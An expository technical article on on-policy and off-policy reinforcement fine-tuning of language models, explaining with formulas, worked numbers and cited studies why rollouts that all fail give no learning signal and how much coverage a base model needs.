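# On-policy and off-policy learning in reinforcement fine-tuning, and why a model's own attempts rarely teach it skills it lacks

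## Learning from one's own outputs and learning from given examples

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that ends the response. Developers train these models in several stages. In some stages, people or another model supply the training text. In others, the model being trained generates its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Training on the model's own fresh output is called on-policy training, and training on any other text is called off-policy training. The difference matters for whether a model can learn a skill by practice if none of its attempts succeed at first.

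### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. A language model fits this definition. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the prompt plus the response so far as the state, the next token as the action, and one whole response as an episode. The next state is the old one with the chosen token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token.

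Write x for the prompt, y for the response, y_t for its token at position t, and π_θ for the policy of a model with parameters θ. The probability of a whole response of T tokens is then a product, with one factor for each token:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Products of this kind shrink very quickly. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,896, which allows about 10^511 different responses of 100 tokens. Almost none of these will ever be sampled, even though nearly all have a probability above zero.

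### What each stage of training does

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. The training algorithm goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues used 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, then about 100 billion more of selected science and reasoning material in a step developers call mid-training. At this point the model has a great deal of knowledge, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

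Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective and changes the data. Each item is now a prompt with an example response worth imitating, and training maximises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where D is the data set and |D| the number of examples in it. A person may have written the response, or a stronger model may have; in that case the stronger model is the teacher and the procedure is a form of distillation. These data sets can be large. The one in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, has 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SFT is close kin to behaviour cloning, the older technique of copying an expert's actions without any reward.

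Reinforcement fine-tuning does without the example response. The model samples its own responses to a set of prompts, a reward function r gives each one a number, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Each complete response sampled during training is called a rollout. The update makes rollouts that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. In the SFT formula y comes from the data set, whereas here it is sampled from π_θ, the model being trained, so only responses the model has produced contribute to the update.

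The reward can come from several sources. Since InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that brought reinforcement learning to language models at scale, many developers have trained a separate reward model on judgements of which of two responses is better. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can check a response by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yang and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made it popular.

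RLVR usually relies on an outcome reward, which gives the whole response one score, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward scores individual steps or tokens. In an example from *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, a model works through an arithmetic problem and ends with the wrong answer, 21. The reward of 0 makes that response less likely, but it carries no information about whether the error was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. A response ten times as long would still receive only one score.

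In arguments about what reinforcement learning adds, "base model" means the model at the start of reinforcement learning, which has often already gone through SFT. For Instella-MoE, this is a checkpoint that has had SFT and a round of preference training, although Liu and colleagues use the label "Base" for an earlier checkpoint that has had neither.

### Behaviour policy and target policy

The terms on-policy and off-policy are older than language models. Reinforcement learning distinguishes the behaviour policy, which picks the actions and so generates the data, from the target policy, which the algorithm evaluates or improves. A method is on-policy if the two are the same and off-policy if they differ.

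The textbook pair is SARSA and Q-learning. Both keep a table Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Both algorithms then move the entry Q(s, a) a little way towards r plus an estimate of what comes next, with a step size α and a discount γ on later rewards:

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

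$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent takes next, including any random action taken to explore. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. Its target policy therefore never explores, although the policy that gathers the data does.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with a task called cliff walking, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. In the usual set-up, one action in ten is random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so an agent that follows it sometimes falls when it acts at random. SARSA's estimates take those random actions into account, so it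 learns a longer route away from the edge.

Off-policy methods can therefore learn from another agent's behaviour or from old recordings, but they can't learn about an action that never appears in the data. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if every action keeps appearing in every state, and SARSA has the same requirement.

Methods that adjust a policy directly, such as reinforcement fine-tuning, have a standard way to correct for a mismatch between the policy that wrote the responses and the policy being trained, called importance sampling. If a behaviour policy b wrote the response, the algorithm multiplies that response's contribution by π_θ(y | x) / b(y | x), so a response counts for more if it is more likely under the target policy π_θ than under b. The correction is right on average but can be extremely noisy. If π_θ gives every token a probability just 1% higher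 than b does, the ratio over a response of 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000.

### How the distinction carries over to language models

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call training on-policy if it uses responses sampled from the current version of the model, and off-policy if the responses come from anywhere else, such as an older version, another model or a person. This usage is looser than the classical one. It counts SFT on textbook solutions as off-policy, even though that involves no reward and a classical researcher would hardly call it reinforcement learning.

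Yang and colleagues find that reinforcement learning on language models is almost entirely on-policy. The usual algorithms are PPO and GRPO; GRPO scores each rollout against the others sampled for the same prompt. Both sample a batch of rollouts, take a few update steps on it and discard it. The first step changes the model slightly, so later steps use rollouts from an earlier version of the model, and an importance ratio corrects for the difference. Yang and colleagues still class these methods as on-policy, which seems fair because the difference is so small.

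Larger gaps between the model that generates rollouts and the model being updated arise in asynchronous training. To keep hardware busy, some machines continue generating rollouts while others update the model, so one batch can mix text from several earlier versions (*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, 2026). Data can become stale even if nobody chooses to reuse it; *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that the model is updated while rollouts are still being written or waiting to be used. *Stale but Stable* (2026) measures this staleness by the log of the importance ratio between the policy being updated and the policy that generated each token, and reports that training with a fixed limit on that ratio becomes more brittle as staleness rises.

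Mismatch can also arise when the sampling software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, and cites a finding by Marek and Ryabinin that corrections that work for staleness fail here. So large systems are rarely strictly on-policy. This probably matters little for the question of missing skills, because a version of the model a few updates old can do roughly what the current one can.

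*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, tells developers that they may use a teacher's responses for SFT and for preference training on fixed pairs, but must not feed them into GRPO as though they were rollouts. The ratio in the GRPO update assumes that an earlier state of the same model wrote the text, so it is meaningless when a teacher wrote it. This rule applies to the standard update, but researchers have also built updates that accept outside text and include their own corrections.

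### Three questions about any training method

People discussing on-policy training tend to conflate three things: where the text came from, whether the data set is fixed or refreshed, and what feedback comes with the text.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish who wrote the training data from whether it is refreshed. Offline training uses a fixed data set, while online training keeps collecting new data. Offline data is usually off-policy, but online data can be off-policy too, as when a teacher writes new solutions every day. Researchers at Thinking Machines, by contrast, used fixed data that the model had written itself. They wanted to train Qwen3-8B on company documents without damaging its ability to chat, so they had it answer a large set of chat prompts and mixed those answers into the training data. The feedback still consisted of example tokens, as in any SFT. Their post rightly puts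 "on-policy" in quotation marks, because after the first few updates the answers came from an older version of the model.

Feedback comes in roughly three forms. Example tokens give a target at every position. A single score judges a whole response. A score per token judges every position in a response that already exists. Five common methods sort as follows:

| Method | Who wrote the text | Fixed or refreshed | Feedback |
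|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or a teacher model | Fixed | Example tokens |
| Preference training on a fixed data set | Usually people or other models | Fixed | One judgement per pair of responses |
| RLVR | The current model | Refreshed throughout | One score per response |
| RLVR on slightly stale rollouts | The same model, some updates earlier | Refreshed, with a delay | One score per response |
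| On-policy distillation | The current model | Refreshed throughout | A score per token, from a teacher |

The preference row covers methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own responses and a teacher model grades every token. Thinking Machines explains the trade-off with chess. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward is like playing without a coach, where the player learns only who won. Imitating a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice will rarely reach.

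SFT and RLVR differ in all three columns, so an experiment that only compares the two can't show which difference produced the result. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, make this objection to much of the earlier work and use distillation to isolate the effect of who writes the training text. The training loss is the gap between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in a text. The teacher writes that text in off-policy distillation, the student writes it in on-policy distillation, and the rest of the training is the same. With small Llama models on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, authorship made almost no difference. The best average accuracy was 72% after training on student-written text and 73% after training on teacher-written text. But in both cases the student got feedback on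 every token from a teacher that the researchers had trained specially for the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about a model that learns only from a pass or a fail.

### Counting successes with pass@k

Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave a standard way to estimate it. Sample n responses to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then work out the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include a correct one, and average over problems:

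$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, then n = 100 and c = 1. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 99/100, or 1%. For k = 10, it gives 10%, the chance that the one correct response is among the ten picked. For k = 100, it gives 100%, because every response is picked. The same problem can therefore look almost hopeless or completely solved, depending on k.

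Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. With a measured rate of 1%, the formula gives 9.6% for k = 10 and 63% for k = 100. Their own estimator is right on average, but its result of 100% for k = 100 may also be unreliable because it rests on a single correct response. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 100 tries about 37% of the time. Drawing more samples than k makes the estimate vary less, and Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem for k up to 100.

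On a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100. A GPT model with the same 12 billion parameters, but without the extra training on public Python code, solved none with one sample, and smaller GPT models stayed near 0% even with 100. With one sample, Codex failed many problems that it could sometimes solve, while the small GPT models hardly ever solved any. A low one-sample score alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish a model that sometimes succeeds from one that almost never does.

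### The claim

The claim to examine is that on-policy training with a pass-or-fail outcome reward learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed. On this view, it can make a skill reliable if the base model shows it once in 100 tries, but not if the base model never shows it. Such a skill has to come from elsewhere, most simply from text that people or another model wrote. Almost no response has a probability of exactly zero, so "never" here means that a correct response is too unlikely to turn up in any number of samples that a developer could realistically draw. Zhao and colleagues use the term effective support for what is within practical reach. The strong version of the claim is that on-policy training cannot add skills, and the weaker version is that it rarely does. Zhao and colleagues' position is closer to the weaker version. They say that on-policy reinforcement learning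 often just shifts probability among behaviours already within reach, though strong exploration or feedback on intermediate steps may extend that reach.

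## Why attempts that all fail teach nothing

In RLVR, a rollout's score determines how strongly the update pushes that rollout's probability up or down. When every rollout for a prompt fails, the usual algorithm sets this push to zero for all of them.

### One training step

The program that checks answers has no useful derivative, so nobody can calculate directly how a small change in the parameters would affect the score. Policy-gradient methods work with the probability of each response instead. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. Because ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient of the expected reward on a prompt x is

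$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Ronald Williams built the REINFORCE algorithm on this formula in 1992. It samples some responses, finds the parameter change that would make each one more likely, multiplies each change by that response's reward, and averages the results. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, only the correct responses contribute to the average change.

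An average over a few samples is noisy. Practical algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from each reward, roughly the score one would expect on that prompt. The result is the advantage. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, trains a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces that network with the group's own average. For a group of G rollouts to the same prompt, with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

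$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of the rollout gets the same advantage.

Suppose the model writes 8 rollouts for a problem and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. Other outcomes give these values:

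| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large advantage. When every rollout fails, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual convention of setting all advantages to zero in this case.

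The last part of the step changes the parameters. PPO and GRPO correct for slightly stale rollouts one token at a time. With ρ_t as the token's importance ratio (current policy over the policy that wrote the rollout), they maximise the average over tokens of

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful rollout gets no further push once its probability is 20% above the old value, and a token in a failed rollout gets none once it is 20% below. Without such a limit, repeated steps on one batch can wreck the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping, the latter because of a very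 bad score on one task.

The ratio multiplies the advantage, so if the advantage is zero, the product is zero whatever the ratio. Many set-ups also add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a reference model, usually the one training began with. This penalty may still change the parameters a little when every attempt at a prompt fails, but it provides no information about the task.

*What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model. Learning began only after the developer switched to easier problems. But zero rewards don't always mean the task is too hard. When a 32-billion-parameter model was training on competition mathematics, 70% of steps showed zero reward, and the developer nearly stopped the run even though the model was learning steadily from the other 30%. In another run, on an arithmetic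 puzzle, the length limit cut off every rollout before the model could finish its answer, so the failures were little evidence of what the model could do.

### How rarity sets the cost

Let p be the chance that one rollout is correct. If the rollouts are independent, a group of G contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G:

| Chance p of a correct rollout | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
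|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| One in a million | 99.9992% | 99.9984% | 99.9936% |

All-failed groups are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a standard set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and it solved fewer than half of them with 32 tries at each. Many training systems now drop such prompts. *DAPO* (2025) popularised a method called dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from the dropped hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism and gives harder prompts more rollouts instead.

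If a model's chance of success on each attempt is p = one in a million, a training step with 48 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt produces 768 attempts, so the first success takes about 1,300 steps on average. There is a 37% chance of no success after 1,300 steps, and it takes about 3,900 steps to have a 95% chance of at least one.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that all 48 prompts need the same skill. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) trains for 200 steps on 17,000 problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a batch size of 512. If the batch size refers to prompts rather than rollouts, plain GRPO with these settings goes through the data about six times and makes about 96 attempts at each problem. If a problem needs its own idea, which the model produces once in a million attempts, the chance of even one success in the whole run is about one in 10,000.

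Probabilities this small arise easily in problems with many steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, then p = q^10. At q = 90%, p is 35%. At q = 50% it is about one in 1,000, and at q = 25% about one in a million. A model can therefore have a reasonable chance at each step and still almost never solve the whole problem. With an outcome reward, even a rollout with nine steps right scores 0. Assuming independence is too pessimistic for models that notice and correct their own mistakes, but as Yang and colleagues point out, one early error can spoil everything that follows.

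However, a long stretch of near-zero reward doesn't prove that a run will never learn. All prompts share the same parameters, so successes on other problems can raise p, and progress can be fast once a success turns up. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem alone, the reward often stayed at zero until the model happened to succeed once, and the model then learned quickly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same pattern on families of programming problems that the starting model never solved, with reward staying near zero for a long time before accuracy suddenly climbed to near-perfect.

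### Penalising the failures

A group of attempts that all fail would still produce an update if wrong answers scored −1 and the algorithm used no group baseline. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) similarly penalizes wrong answers, and more heavily the more confident the model was in them. These penalties make the sampled wrong answers less likely, but the probability they lose may go to other wrong answers instead of a correct one.

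For each possible next token v, the model computes a number z_v, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows how a penalty changes a model's logits. The penalised token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that at a decisive point the model gives 60% to a wrong token A, almost 40% to another wrong token B, and one in a million to the right token C. A penalty on A that lowers its logit by 0.4 raises B's by 0.4 and C's by 0.000001. The model now favours the other wrong token, with B at about 60% and A at about 40%, while C still has about one in a million. The next penalty will probably fall on B and move much of that probability back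 to A.

The effect can also be harmful. If the penalised response was already unlikely, most of the probability it loses goes to whatever the model was most confident in. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for single outputs and calls it the squeezing effect. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it narrows a model's range of attempts during reinforcement learning. *BroRL* (2025) similarly concludes that a batch dominated by failures raises the probability of tokens that weren't sampled. This helps if the unsampled probability is concentrated on correct tokens and hurts if it is concentrated on wrong ones. The harmful case is much more likely on a problem the model never solves.

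Even so, penalties can work very well on problems within the model's reach. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the incorrect rollouts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on its starting version's pass@k at almost all values of k up to 256. Qwen3-4B, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, reached 94.0% on the MATH test set with one sample, against 93.9% after ordinary GRPO. But the same model already scored 94.5% with that mode switched on, so it already had the skill. Penalising mistakes works if the model's next most likely answer is correct, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines existing knowledge rather than adding new behaviour.

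### Searching more widely

A model that never samples a success might find one if its samples were more varied. The simplest way to vary them is to raise the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting exploration as broader but undirected.

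In a toy example, a solution needs one unusual token with a chance of one in a million and 500 routine tokens with a chance of 99% each, and there is a single alternative at every point. Doubling the temperature raises the chance of the unusual token to about one in 1,000. It also lowers the chance of each routine token to about 91%, so the chance of getting all 500 right falls from 0.7% to less than one in 10^20. The effect is less severe in real text, where many slips do no harm, but the higher temperature still flattens the probabilities at every token.

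Entropy bonuses have a similar weakness. They reward the model for high entropy, which means keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) argues that this penalises confidence everywhere, even where it is justified, and so makes the model's attempts varied but incoherent.

Qu and colleagues tested the idea on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times out of 128, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Plain reinforcement learning eventually got some reward on about 6% of them. Adding an entropy bonus left the share of solvable problems about the same, while entropy rose sharply early in training and never came back down. Raising the upper clipping limit, so that rare successes could change the model more, did no better. A third variant rewarded the model for pass@k instead of single attempts, and it did worse the larger k was, because pass@k for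 a problem depends only on p and is also close to zero when p is. The experiment used one small model, but it is a fairly direct test because it used problems where exploration should matter most. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, likewise found that rewarding diversity did not get training started on a graph-search task.

Larger groups do help, but they take more compute per step. For small p, doubling the number of rollouts halves the number of steps to a first success, so the total number of rollouts stays the same. At p = 1%, going from 16 to 64 rollouts cuts the share of all-failed groups from 85% to 53%, which may well justify the extra compute. At p = one in a million, a single prompt needs about 693,000 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success. More sampling may also bring diminishing returns. *From Trial-and-Error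 to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that beyond a certain number of samples, further attempts rarely solve any new problems. Its experiments used at most 640 attempts per problem, so they provide little evidence about what a million attempts would solve.

### Three ways to lack a skill

When people say that a model "can't" do something, they may mean any of three things, and each one calls for a different response.

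**The probability of a correct solution is exactly zero.** Truncated sampling can cause this, although a softmax alone can't, because e^z is positive for every z. In top-p sampling, a common setting, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, here 0.95, and discards the rest. If every correct solution needs a discarded token, no number of attempts will produce a correct solution. Deng and colleagues used this setting for their 640 attempts. Zhu and colleagues also used it for testing, and for one model they kept only the 20 most likely tokens as well. A score of zero in such a test doesn't show that the model would never succeed in training, where developers often sample from the full distribution. The remedy is to change the sampling settings.

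**Success is too rare for the budget.** The model has some chance of producing a correct solution, but the run ends before it does. Whether a skill is missing in this sense therefore depends on the computing budget as well as the model. More rollouts help, and so does anything that raises the chance of success on each attempt, such as a hint. Qu and colleagues found that giving the model a short opening from a human-written solution can substantially raise its chance of success on problems it otherwise keeps failing. In such cases, the model can evidently do much of the rest itself.

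The model may not know a fact, definition or technique that every sound solution needs, yet it can still get the answer right now and then. Answers on the AIME, an American competition and a popular source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right once in 1,000 tries on average. The checking program gives a correct guess a reward of 1, and the update makes the model more likely to guess that number but teaches it no mathematics. More sampling only produces more lucky guesses, so the missing knowledge has to come from outside the model's own attempts.

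A pass@k of zero is consistent with all three. A pass@k slightly above zero is also inconclusive, since the successes may be flukes.

### When a success is not enough

A model may still fail to learn a problem after its first success, as Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They trained three small models on mathematics with GRPO and followed the hard problems, which the starting model solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout for it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time once accuracy on separate test problems had levelled off. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed, so the rows below don't add up to 100%.

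| Model | Learned | Unlearnable despite correct rollouts | No correct rollout in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

On many hard problems, the model never produced a successful attempt to learn from, as we would expect when success is rare. But among the problems that did produce successes and had a consistent outcome, the model still failed to learn roughly half.

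To test whether some problems went unlearned because they had too few successes, Chen, He and Zhao sampled 32 rollouts per problem and kept one correct and seven wrong, reusing earlier correct rollouts when there was no new one. Every group then had the same advantages as in the worked example, +2.65 for the correct rollout and −0.38 for each wrong one. Still, only the learnable problems improved. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 rollouts each, made no meaningful difference, and neither did raising the clipping limit or removing the KL penalty.

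The small model was also fine-tuned on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, including solutions to 200 of the unlearnable problems. It improved on the other problems but hardly at all on these. So the obstacle isn't limited to on-policy training, and a model given a correct solution may still not learn the method. However, the test was small, with 800 examples and a model of half a billion parameters.

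Two further measurements suggest why some problems stay unlearnable. First, the researchers computed the gradient from each problem's correct rollouts, which is the parameter change that training on them would produce, and compared its direction across problems. Gradients from easy problems pointed in similar directions. Those from unlearnable problems aligned with almost no others, including one another, so progress on other problems did little for them. Second, GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning in rollouts that had reached the right answer, and it gave clearly lower marks to those on unlearnable problems. An outcome reward reinforces these flawed solutions as strongly as sound ones. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region in space but mistook the region for a flat square, computed an area of 256, and multiplied by an unjustified 1/8 to get the correct answer, 32.

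Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the models represent these problems badly and that reinforcement learning can't easily repair this. Their evidence is suggestive but mostly correlational. Practising on similar problems and on sub-problems, which GPT-5 wrote, didn't help much, even though the models learned the sub-problems well. Mid-training looks more promising. In two versions of a Llama model mid-trained on 20 billion tokens, the gradients of hard problems agreed much better with those of the other problems. But the researchers didn't check whether the hard problems then became learnable.

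"Unlearnable" is also a strong word for a result that depends on a 10% threshold and on when training stops. In longer runs, reward on some of these problems suddenly rose, but accuracy on the separate test problems fell at the same time, which looks more like memorising answers than learning a skill. All three models are small by current standards, so the share of such problems could be quite different in a frontier model.

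## How much the base model must already know

A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts needs about a million attempts for its first success if it simply keeps trying. A better algorithm might need fewer, for instance by avoiding attempts that resemble earlier failures, and theorists have begun to work out how many fewer. In the settings they study, the number of attempts needed depends on how much probability the base model already gives to good responses. An algorithm that receives only pass-or-fail feedback can escape this dependence only under strong extra assumptions.

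### Coverage and best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a checking program and requires no training. It draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each response is correct with probability p, the first correct one takes 1/p draws on average. All N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most 1/(pN).

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, build a measure of the whole model from this, which they call response coverage. Write Y*_x for the set of best responses to a prompt x. Then

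$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

C_π is the number of samples it takes to find a best response, averaged over prompts, so a lower value means better coverage. The failure rate of best-of-N is at most C_π/N, so N = C_π/ε samples per prompt are enough to keep it at or below ε.

One very hard prompt can dominate the average. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 99 prompts and once in a million tries on the hundredth. Its C_π is about 10,000, which suggests that a failure rate of 5% requires 200,000 samples per prompt. But ten samples per prompt bring the failure rate down to about 1%, because the hard prompt is only 1% of the prompts. Other measures of coverage avoid this problem by measuring the share of prompts or responses that the model covers badly.

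### How next-token training builds coverage

Base models get most of their coverage from next-token training, although nothing in the training objective refers to it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why it appears anyway. They use a measure called the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

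Here π̂ is the trained model and π_D is the distribution its training texts come from. The profile is the chance that a response drawn from π_D is at least N times less likely under π̂ than under π_D. If we replace π_D with a policy that does some task well, the profile is roughly how far best-of-N, with about N samples, falls short of that policy. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

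Developers usually judge next-token training by its cross-entropy loss. The part of this loss that a better model could remove is a KL divergence, the average of log(π_D/π̂) over responses drawn from π_D. A low KL guarantees good coverage, since Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e). But KL adds up over tokens, so it tends to grow with the length of the text, and the guarantee soon becomes useless. With a KL of 5, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% through this bound would take roughly e^50 samples, or 5 × 10^21.

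Coverage can be much better than the KL implies. Suppose one response in 1,000 in the true distribution uses a certain technique, and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them uses it. The best-fitting model may then give the technique a probability of zero, which makes the KL infinite. But the model misses only 0.1% of the true distribution, so its coverage profile is still excellent.

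The general theorem has the same character. For the model that best fits n training examples, the bound is roughly

$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\cdot\frac{a}{n} + \frac{b}{n}$$

where a and b measure how many different models the architecture can express, at a fine and a coarse resolution respectively. The bound has no explicit dependence on the length of the response. The reason lies in the logarithm. On an example that the model makes N times less likely than π_D does, its log-likelihood is lower by log N. A model with many such examples would fit the training data worse than π_D itself, so it can't be the best fit. The proof assumes that the architecture can express π_D exactly.

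Next-token training gives a model good coverage of a skill only if the skill appears often enough in the training data. In the example, the model that never saw the technique has excellent coverage of its training distribution, but best-of-N would fail on any task that requires the technique.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task, where KL kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best starting point for later training. Instead, they propose a tournament in which they compare each checkpoint with every other, counting the held-out examples it makes at least N times less likely than the other does. They then choose the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. On the graph task, this picked models with better pass@k than choosing by KL did.

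### Few rewards, many samples

A very general lower bound on the cost of reinforcement learning comes from Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They count two costs separately: how many responses the algorithm samples, and how many it sends for grading. The algorithm may explore as cleverly as it likes. Its goal is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model π_ref:

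$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy that does this best, π*, multiplies the base model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which any response has to gain probability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, this factor never exceeds exp(R_max/β). The theorem is that, in the worst case, the number of sampled responses must satisfy

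$$n_{\text{sample}} \gtrsim \min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\right\}$$

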